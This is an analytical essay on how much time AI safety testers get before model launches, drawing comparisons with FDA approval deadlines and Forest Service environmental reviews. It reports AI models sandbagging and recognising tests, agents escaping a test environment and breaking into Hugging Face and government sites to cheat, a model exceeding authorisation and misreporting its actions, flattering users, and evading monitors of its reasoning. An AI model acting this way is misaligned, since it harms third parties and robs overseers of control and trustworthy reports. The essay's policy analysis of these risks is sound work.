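A developer may withdraw a model before a long review of it is finished. Suppose a team had started a 26-month study of GPT-4.5 on its release date, February 27, 2025. OpenAI stopped offering the model to developers that July, less than five months into the study, and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for June 27, 2026. The team would publish its findings in late April 2027, ten months after the scheduled removal. The findings would then matter only if they also applied to newer models, and the team would have to test those models to find out.

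## What safety testers can find in days or weeks

Safety testers often have only days or weeks before a release, so they have to choose between tests. A computer can run a model through thousands of questions overnight, but testing whether the model would help a beginner carry out a laboratory procedure takes longer, because someone has to recruit beginners, supervise them and wait for cells to grow.

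### Which tests fit before a launch

Automated benchmarks are the quickest tests. A program gives the model a fixed list of tasks and marks the answers. Scripted attacks work similarly. The program sends prompts that got past the safeguards of earlier models and counts how many still succeed. A company can run these tests on many machines at once to finish sooner, and repeat them on every new checkpoint.

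The drawback is that somebody has to think of the problem in advance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add that most pre-release tests don't resemble ordinary use and are easy for a model to recognise. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

Experts can look for problems that nobody has written a test for, but they need time to invent scenarios, read the answers and follow up the odd ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The specialists scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. Asking an expert to predict how a novice would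 do is presumably quicker than running a trial with novices, but it produces an opinion. Human trials produce a measurement but take longer, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

Another slow test is to deliberately retrain a model to be dangerous, to see how much harm someone else could do with it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. That review alone took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the final procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, much as an agency answers comments on a draft EIS.

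Long tasks for AI agents are harder to classify. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can complete a software project that would take a skilled person 100 hours. If the task already exists and the agent works five times as fast as that person, she can run ten 20-hour attempts in parallel and have the results the next day. If the task doesn't exist, she has to write it, make sure the model can't cheat, and perhaps pay a programmer to spend 100 hours on it for comparison, which is too much work for a one-week testing window.

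When testers find a problem, developers may retrain the model or add a filter, and testers then have to check that the change worked and did not cause a new problem. They can rerun an automated test in a day, but they have to bring the panel of experts back to repeat its work.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months (TechBriefly, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023.

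One person testing o3, which OpenAI released that same month, said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times finding that OpenAI had committed itself to checking for misuse with specially retrained versions of its models, but had done so only with older, less capable ones. The safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. These tests need custom data and outside experts, so they are among the first that a hurried team would be tempted to drop.

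The other complaint was that testers sometimes examined checkpoints rather than the final model. A former technical employee called this bad practice because customers would receive a different version from the one tested.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also pointed out that no standard required it to test retrained versions, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

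The reply does not dispute that testers had less time. The disagreement is about whether they needed more, which the press accounts cannot settle. Those accounts come from people who were unhappy enough to talk to a newspaper, and they don't identify a danger in o3 that a longer test would have caught.

GPT-4o had drawn a similar complaint in 2024. Windows Central repeats an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI, however, states that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it used the weaknesses they found in early checkpoints to write tests for later ones.

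Both accounts could be true, since the experts may have worked on early versions while the safety team had little time with the final one. A company can easily cancel a party, but once it has told people a date, an executive who wants to delay has to explain why. The General Services Administration put itself in a similar position by choosing building sites before the impact statements were ready.

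GPT-4 gives a rough idea of what a shorter window can miss. Its testers reportedly discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months, or about 60 days. They still had about four months to do something about them before the launch. If they had started a week before the launch and worked at the same speed, they would have been late:

60 days to reach the finding − 7 days before launch = 53 days after launch

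That is more than seven weeks, not counting the time to redesign that the timing test also requires. If developers needed another three weeks to retrain and retest the model, the improved version would reach customers about ten weeks after the original. At OpenAI's recent pace, the next model would probably be out by then.

The calculation assumes that a later team would take as long to find the same thing. GPT-4's testers were exploring a new kind of system and may have spent some of their two months working out what to look for. They or others could then turn the discovery into an automated test and run it on the next model in an afternoon. Two months is therefore a better estimate of the time needed to find an unfamiliar danger than of the time needed to check for a known one.

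### What outside testers could do in 2026

METR recently ran a quick test of Claude Mythos 5. Its staff used the model through an API, the connection developers use to send requests to a model. They also had a little extra information from Anthropic and their own knowledge of earlier models. They chose 38 of their hardest software tasks, which METR called a minimal set meant to give a quick upper limit on what the model could do.

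METR's tests did not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. If a model fails most of the hardest tasks, testers can conclude that its abilities stop somewhere below them. Mythos 5 did too well for METR to draw that conclusion, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. To find the limit by testing alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks.

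During the test, Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But because the tasks had not established the limit of the model's abilities, that conclusion also depended on the trend among earlier models and on information from Anthropic. Outside testing matters most when a new model departs from the trend, which is also when the trend is least useful as evidence.

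Hard tasks have remained scarce. In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their report that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure."

How much a tester can learn in a week depends partly on what the company gives her. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints and some of its own test results. For tests on biology or hacking, it also provided versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This can expose "sandbagging", in which a model detects that it is being tested and does badly to hide what it can do. A tester who sees only the answers might need many more experiments to tell sandbagging from inability.

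According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used this access to have an AI review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped establish that the model was probably not sandbagging, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR considered the evaluation a big step forward, but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

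OpenAI's account of its outside testing does not specify how many days the testers had with GPT-5, so a reader of the published results can't tell whether a group found nothing because there was little to find or because it ran out of time. The contracts can also delay a warning. Under the terms OpenAI has published, testers must submit their findings for written approval before publishing them, and OpenAI treats the output of an unreleased model as confidential. An outside tester can alert the company before the launch but needs its permission to alert anyone else.

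Governments have sometimes obtained more time. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 2026. Testers could therefore work on a finished model that some customers already had, while OpenAI could still decide how to offer it to everyone else.

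### Reviews that finish after the next launch

Outside reviewers can also study the company's own safety analysis, which may tell them more than a week of prompting would. The difficulty is that the company has to write the analysis first. In 2026 METR published four reviews of risk assessments by Anthropic:

| What Anthropic assessed | METR's review | Time between | Frontier models Anthropic released in between |
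|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, released Feb 5 | Mar 12 | 5 weeks | none |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models | May 8 | 13 weeks | Mythos Preview |
| Misalignment in its models as of Jul 15 | Oct 20 | 14 weeks | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Automated research by its models as of Jul 15 | Nov 5 | 16 weeks | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

For Opus 4.6, the count in the table starts at the model's release. Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that the model would secretly undermine people's work, is dated February 11, six days after the launch. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR (2026) arranged to review that as well. The exchange could still improve the public explanation of the risk, but it came too late to affect the decision to release.

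The May 8 review covered a different part of the risk from the same model. METR (2026) again received a revised text and reviewed it separately. By then, Anthropic's partners had had access to Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, for a month.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training.

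A finding that a safeguard works may still hold for the next model, but testers have to check again whether each new model is too weak to be dangerous. When Jurkovic and colleagues published in October, Anthropic's customers had been using the 5.1 models for seven weeks.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The 14 weeks also include the time Anthropic spent writing that report and checking the review before publication, so giving METR less time to read would have removed only part of the delay.

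METR's review of the section on automated research was more thorough because it drew on the 11 weeks METR's staff spent at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

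This result and that of METR's quick test of Mythos 5 in June can both be right, since a model may reach a warning threshold well before it can run whole research projects unaided. But only the longer investigation raised the possibility that a model Anthropic already had in July was past that threshold. METR published the longer investigation on November 5, and Anthropic released its 5.2 models four days later.

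Late reviews can still be useful. Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were criticizing how the company assesses risk, so the criticism also applies to the next model unless Anthropic changes its methods. A reviewer who expects to finish after the next launch may therefore do more good by examining the methods than by testing the model.

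### Drugs approved just before a deadline

There are too few frontier models to show statistically whether hurried testers miss more dangers. Medicine provides better data, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided on hundreds of drugs and records what went wrong afterwards. Since 1992 it has worked to deadlines agreed with the pharmaceutical industry, which pays fees that help fund the reviews. The usual limit is 10 months, or six for drugs that fill an important medical need.

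In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, Zucker and Avorn, published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. For each group, they counted how many the agency later withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, which alerts doctors to a severe risk. The FDA replied that the data contained errors and that its own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter corrected the figures that summer:

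| Version | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, 1993–2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |
| Corrected, extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, and said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of its own. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few warnings can change the result noticeably. The drugs approved near a deadline had nearly five times the rate of the others in the original study, three times after the correction, and about twice in the extended data from Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

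Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) later looked for an explanation in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that these problems arose near the end of the review, when officials facing the deadline may have spent too little time on the drug's label and on plans for managing its risks. For an AI model, the corresponding work would be setting the safeguards and writing the system card.

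Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might accept this. A missed deadline is obvious at once, and Congress can cut the agency's funding for it. The consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. An executive with a launch date faces much the same choice, because customers and rivals notice a delay immediately, while a weak safeguard may go unnoticed for months.

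Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the link between deadlines and safety. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that the later study still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. For example, a drug with ambiguous trial results might take longer to review and also be more likely to cause harm, even if the deadline had no effect. Carpenter and colleagues had tried to deal with this problem by matching similar drugs. When Schick and colleagues used cleaned data and allowed for such factors, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but his objections don't depend on that.

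The drug studies therefore give reason to suspect, but don't prove, that deadline pressure harms safety reviews. They also concern reviewers with far more time and power than most AI testers. An FDA reviewer who runs short of time after nine months can recommend refusing the drug, while METR's staff had no authority to stop the release of Mythos 5. However, an AI company can correct its model for every customer overnight, while a drug company can't correct tablets that patients already have at home.

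### Why the number of days can mislead

Carpenter and colleagues illustrate the effect of time limits with a dean who tells professors to spend no more than 30 minutes marking a term paper. The rule affects a professor who normally takes an hour, but not one who takes 15 minutes. Similarly, cutting the testing window from six months to two weeks makes no difference if the useful tests take ten days.

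In 2025, OpenAI essentially defended itself by saying that its tests had become quicker. Automation saves the hours people once spent typing prompts and marking answers. A team that receives the final model a week before launch may already have spent two months studying checkpoints. Testers also reuse, on each new model, the tests that developers wrote for earlier ones.

All of this helps most when the new model resembles the old one. Anthropic's August report uses experience with earlier models as partial evidence that the current ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened between the last checkpoint testers examined and the released version, months of earlier work could give false reassurance.

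The most developed attempt to learn more from a short testing period is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes the model's last reply, and has the new model write a new one. Automated graders then look for bad behaviour in the new replies and count how often it occurs. OpenAI uses this rate to predict how the new model will behave after release, and can later compare the prediction with real conversations.

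OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, researchers wrote down their predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before they saw the real rates. For the other models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

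According to The Decoder, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time. Predicting whether an error rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself, but it is useful to know before a launch that a problem is about to get worse. For the behaviours whose rates changed most, the method did better than the difficult prompts OpenAI was already using to make launch decisions.

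The method also makes models less likely to recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It classified almost all the items in traditional test sets as tests.

OpenAI extended the method to agents by taking 120,000 sessions its employees had run with GPT-5.4 and replaying them with GPT-5.5. Another model simulated the responses of the files and programs the agent tried to use, so that the untested agent wouldn't act on live systems. OpenAI knew before deployment that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A team that had to wait for colleagues to complain would have found out later.

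Once a company has built the system, its testers can examine more situations by running more computers, so the number of days matters less. But common problems benefit much more than rare ones. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The chance of seeing a rare failure at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Testers who simulate one million replies have only about a 10% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in ten million replies. For a 95% chance, they would need about 30 million replies, even if the graders never missed anything. If users sent 100 million messages a day, the same failure would happen about ten times on the first day.

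Old conversations also reflect how people used the old model. Once people know that a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, they will ask for it in ways that the old conversations don't include. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests, which still depend on people thinking of what could go wrong. Outside testers also lack access to the company's private conversations. When OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

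Automated searches can also miss evidence that a company already has. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. That group contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the evidence existed before the launch, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. A broader automated search of 481 million transcripts then found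 all four incidents and no others as serious.

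## How much time there is to object, delay or withdraw

Anthropic took about seven months to notice the fourth break-in. But even when someone spots a problem on the day it appears, the warning has to reach a person who can stop the project or launch, and reach them before the commitment point. Federal agencies have traditionally had to set aside time for this, while at Anthropic and OpenAI the time available mostly depends on the launch schedule.

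### From a draft to a decision

Suppose a hydrologist finds, midway through a review, that a planned logging road would cross an unstable slope. She can tell the line officer that afternoon and keep telling him until he signs the record of decision. People outside the agency have had to comment within set periods. Under the 1978 rules of the Council on Environmental Quality, they had at least 45 days for the draft EIS. The agency answered their comments in the final EIS and then generally had to wait at least 30 days before deciding.

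Agencies usually took longer than the 30-day minimum. The Council on Environmental Quality found that the median time between the final EIS and the record of decision was 2.8 months, and the mean was 5.3 months. It concluded that something other than its 30-day rule was delaying decisions. The rules never set a maximum, so an agency could leave a finished EIS without a decision indefinitely.

An opponent who reads the final EIS during those 2.8 months can still write to the line officer, but the timing test limits what she can usefully ask for. If engineers need six months to design another route for the road, even an objection made on the first day would lead to a new design more than three months after a typical decision, so the line officer would have to agree to wait. Without delaying the decision, he could grant a smaller request, such as a wider culvert, or choose "no action", which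 needs no redesign.

### Appeals after the decision, objections before it

People who disagreed with a Forest Service decision could once appeal to a more senior official within 45 days of its announcement. Congress ordered a different system at the end of 2011, and since 2013 opponents have had to object before the line officer signs the decision. Under the 2013 rules, the agency publishes its finished analysis with a draft decision, and people who commented earlier in the review normally have 45 days to object. Agency employees can object only as private citizens, on their own time.

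The newer system is better timed because people object before the ranger has committed to a decision. They ask him to change a draft, whereas appealing meant asking him to reverse a decision he had signed and announced.

The best evidence on who objects, and when objecting works, comes from the older system. *Project risk and appeals in U.S. Forest Service planning* (Stern, Predmore and colleagues, 2012) combined the survey of 489 team leaders with the agency's appeal records. Opponents had appealed 132 of the 489 decisions, or 27%. In 88 of those cases, the agency dismissed the appeal or upheld the decision. In the other 44, the agency withdrew or reversed the decision, or the opponents sued.

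The table lists the factors that together best predicted an appeal. The odds of an appeal are the chance that someone appeals divided by the chance that nobody does. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 would raise an average project's chance of an appeal from 27% to 56%.

| Factor | Odds of an appeal multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Project includes timber or other forest products | 3.5 |
| Each step up in expected controversy (low, moderate, high) | 2.3 |
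| Team leader had taken the agency's course on social impacts | 2.1 |
| Each step up in complexity (three levels) | 1.6 |
| Each additional level at which staff changed (team, leader, decision maker) | 1.3 |
| Each point of belief that public involvement should win support (five-point scale) | 0.76 |
| Each point of agreement that the decision matched the team's consensus (five-point scale) | 0.67 |

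Line officers faced fewer appeals when they agreed with their teams. With the level of controversy held constant, a one-point increase in agreement would cut an average project's chance of an appeal from 27% to about 20%. A hydrologist could mention this to a ranger who is inclined to ignore her analysis of a slope.

She shouldn't rely on it too heavily. The leaders answered the survey after their reviews had ended, so an appeal could have affected how they remembered the level of agreement. A decision that the team disliked may also have been a worse decision. And the model was not very good at predicting individual cases. It classified 79% of projects correctly, but predicting no appeals at all would have been right 72% of the time.

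Team leaders' ratings of whether their team had used the best available science were not related to appeals. But nearly all the leaders rated their science highly, so the survey was unlikely to detect a difference.

Once opponents had appealed, the agency did worse if staff had changed during the review or if the team had relied on meeting interest groups separately. It also did worse when the project was meant to reduce the risk of fire, although those projects drew fewer appeals. Stern and colleagues suggest that few people oppose fire prevention in principle, so an appeal against such a project more often points to a real fault in the process.

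### Which periods remain

The rule changes of 2025 and 2026 removed some of these periods but not others. The table compares the older system with the one that now applies to USDA.

| Opportunity to object | Before the changes | USDA projects now |
|---|---|---|
| Comments at the start | During scoping | The notice of intent must invite them |
| Comments on a draft EIS | At least 45 days | Only if the official chooses to publish a draft |
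| Wait between final EIS and decision | At least 30 days | None required, as one document can contain both |
| Forest Service objections | 45 days in most cases | Rest on a separate 2011 law, which the council's repeal of its own rules did not affect |
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days under the December 2026 law |

Outside the Forest Service, a USDA agency can therefore take comments at the start of a review and publish nothing more until it announces its decision. Early comments do well on the timing test because the project is still easy to change, but commenters have only the proposal to read. If the hydrologist finds the unstable slope in month eight, comments made in month one can't address her finding.

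Agencies may bring back the draft when they rewrite their procedures under the December law, which its supporters say puts public comment into the statute. Only people who commented can now sue, so an opponent who misses the comment period also loses the chance to sue.

### Who can object inside an AI company

A safety researcher who finds a serious problem in a new model also needs a way to reach the decision maker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes how the company approves its risk reports. Experts draft a report and get comments from colleagues, as they do when assessing a new model. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans.

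The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, receive the decision and the comments only after that. They have to approve a report themselves only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

A researcher's written criticism therefore reaches the people who decide, and later their overseers. However, Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so at its recent pace one or two frontier models could come out between reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of concluding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks, but staff may be using the model in the meantime.

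Anthropic sends outside reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. These 30 days normally come after the chief executive has approved the report, whereas NEPA's 30 days came before the agency's decision. Anthropic wants to move the outside review ahead of the board's and may later require this. For now, it must commission a full outside review only if the models are highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the trust requests a review.

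Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to him. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly but sets no deadline. In February 2026, it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). These channels are for cases where someone may have skipped a required step, so a researcher who thinks the company followed every step but reached the wrong answer has to use the ordinary comments.

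An analyst inside Anthropic once had a stronger argument for delay. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy think tank, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, such commitments have depended mainly on the company's position relative to its competitors. For example, it will delay a highly capable model as long as necessary if it clearly leads the field. In other cases it can still pause, but someone has to persuade it to.

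At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from several departments, reviews models first. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group can ask for more testing or stronger protections instead of recommending release. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. In *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, Peters reported in 2024 that the committee would have the authority to delay a launch, and that executives would brief it on the safety tests for major models.

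Anthropic's rules on risk reports and governance set no minimum time between the final test results and a launch. OpenAI's descriptions of the advisory group's work give the order of the steps but no number of days. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, one of the laws OpenAI (2026) has matched its practices to, doesn't require a wait either. It lets a company publish its safety report on the day it releases the model.

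Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its own coding tools for 24 hours, the clearest fixed wait at either company. OpenAI also restricted Astra before staff could use it as a coding agent, but the Michael Dukakis Institute does not say how long the restriction lasted. The institute adds that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new safety requirements.

Without a minimum wait, the time to object depends on when the last test finishes. If results arrive on Friday evening for a Tuesday launch, the researcher has the weekend and Monday to check them, write them up and convince an executive. She also has to ask for a delay, whereas the old 30-day rule required an agency to wait whether or not anyone asked.

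### About two weeks for GPT-5.6

Four cases from 2026 suggest how companies use this freedom. In the earliest, the objection came from outside the company. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first, with officials "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. It was reportedly the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

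The officials worried about what malicious users could do with such a capable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 15 days after Altman spoke to staff. The delay may have been longer or shorter than 15 days, depending on when OpenAI had originally planned to launch.

Fifteen days is a third of the old minimum comment period for a draft EIS. That was enough time for officials to try a finished model, but not to run slower tests, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

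### The delays to Astra and its successor

The next delay came after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal hacking test. OpenAI disclosed this in July, then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for GPT-6 Astra, while it isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring. It held back one large training run for future models until August 28. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

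OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's release, and used some of the time to build a test based on the break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests with its safeguards off, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Six days later it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the new test related to the model's training, and to warn that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. An outside expert would have wanted both pieces of information before the launch.

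GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), but on September 28 OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar."

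Kanchwala explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that does badly on both might delete files it was told to leave alone and not report it.

News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release it. The next model in the line to reach customers was GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement. Customers waited between two and six weeks longer for an upgrade than they would have with an October launch.

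This is the clearest case of in-house analysts stopping the launch of a frontier model, and they did it before the planned launch month began. But the same test results might not have stopped a launch in a quieter month. OpenAI had just paused training for the second time in three months, after its agents exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. We also don't know how often executives overrule such concerns, because those cases are less likely to be reported in the press.

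Outsiders could comment only after OpenAI had decided to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what the two evaluations meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

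The remaining case is Anthropic's rollback of Claude Fable for part of the summer of 2026. Brinton had to allow for the gap when comparing Anthropic's public and internal models. This confirms that the rollback happened, but not what prompted it, who asked for it or exactly how long it lasted. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether an in-house objection can get a released model withdrawn.

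### What a withdrawal can undo

A late objection to a road often can't undo the damage, because nobody can put back the trees that were cut down. AI companies run most of their models on their own computers, so they can replace a model for every customer within hours or days.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off before the launch, but that it had gone ahead because test scores and early users' reactions were good. It began rolling the update back three days after release, once users had noticed the problem too.

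Fixing a model may also take less time than moving a road. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique written after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1, estimates that the company could train that model "largely within a week". The seven-week wait for GPT-6.2 suggests that training is only part of the work, although OpenAI may have spent some of that time on unrelated improvements.

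A quick withdrawal still doesn't undo what the model did while customers had it:

harmful answers = harmful answers per day × days until withdrawal

If a model gives dangerous help 50 times a day, and the company needs 20 days to notice and two more to act, the model will have given that help 1,100 times. Taking it offline won't remove the instructions people already have or repair any hospital network they have used them to damage.

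Most of those 22 days are spent noticing the problem, so the value of a late objection depends on how quickly someone detects the harm. With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring every customer task in which the model uses tools. When the monitor detects a possibly unauthorised action, it can pause the task and prompt a ChatGPT user to check the action. For developers using the API, the task stops. This is in effect an automatic objection to a single action before it does much damage. But the company found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade the monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded.

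Customers can also make a withdrawal harder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. A business that has built its customer service around a model has more to lose, because it may have to retest everything on the replacement. The longer a model stays in use, the more people will oppose withdrawing it, and the stronger the evidence against it will have to be.

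When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it), the release is permanent because people can copy them to their own computers. OpenAI could take down the download page for gpt-oss, but it could not delete the copies. An objection to open weights therefore has to succeed before release, much as an objection to a dam has to succeed before construction. This made the several weeks that outside reviewers spent on OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss more valuable than the same weeks would have been for a hosted model, which the company could withdraw.

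Withdrawal also cannot prevent harm that happens before release. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of GovAI warning that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they had safeguards switched off during the tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack on Hugging Face.

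People outside OpenAI could not have objected to those tests, because they didn't know about them. Even a public comment period before launch would have come too late for Hugging Face. Only the staff who ran the tests or watched the agents could have objected in time, and the company's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them, which at least gives its safety researchers a chance to object.

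## Ways to fit longer analysis to a fast release cycle

OpenAI's alignment evaluation gives its safety researchers a chance to object before staff start using a model, but it doesn't guarantee them a minimum number of days. A company could make more time for analysis by reusing one long study for several models, requiring a waiting period for each model, testing earlier, or pausing at a set level of capability until its safeguards are adequate. How well each method works depends on how much time it gives, when that time starts, who can shorten it, and how the method fails.

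### One long study and many short ones

Federal agencies can already reuse a long study through tiered review. An agency studies a whole programme once, then relies on that study in a shorter review of each project. For example, the Forest Service might spend three years studying how logging affects streams and goshawks across an entire forest. Its review of a single timber sale can then focus on the slope, road and stand of trees involved.

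The Clean Air Task Force compared review times for energy projects in 2026 and found that a tiered EIS was faster than an ordinary one. The median tiered EA was also faster than a full EIS, but this is weaker evidence that tiering saves time, since EAs are usually faster anyway. Agencies may also choose tiering for their easier projects, and few of the clean energy reviews used it.

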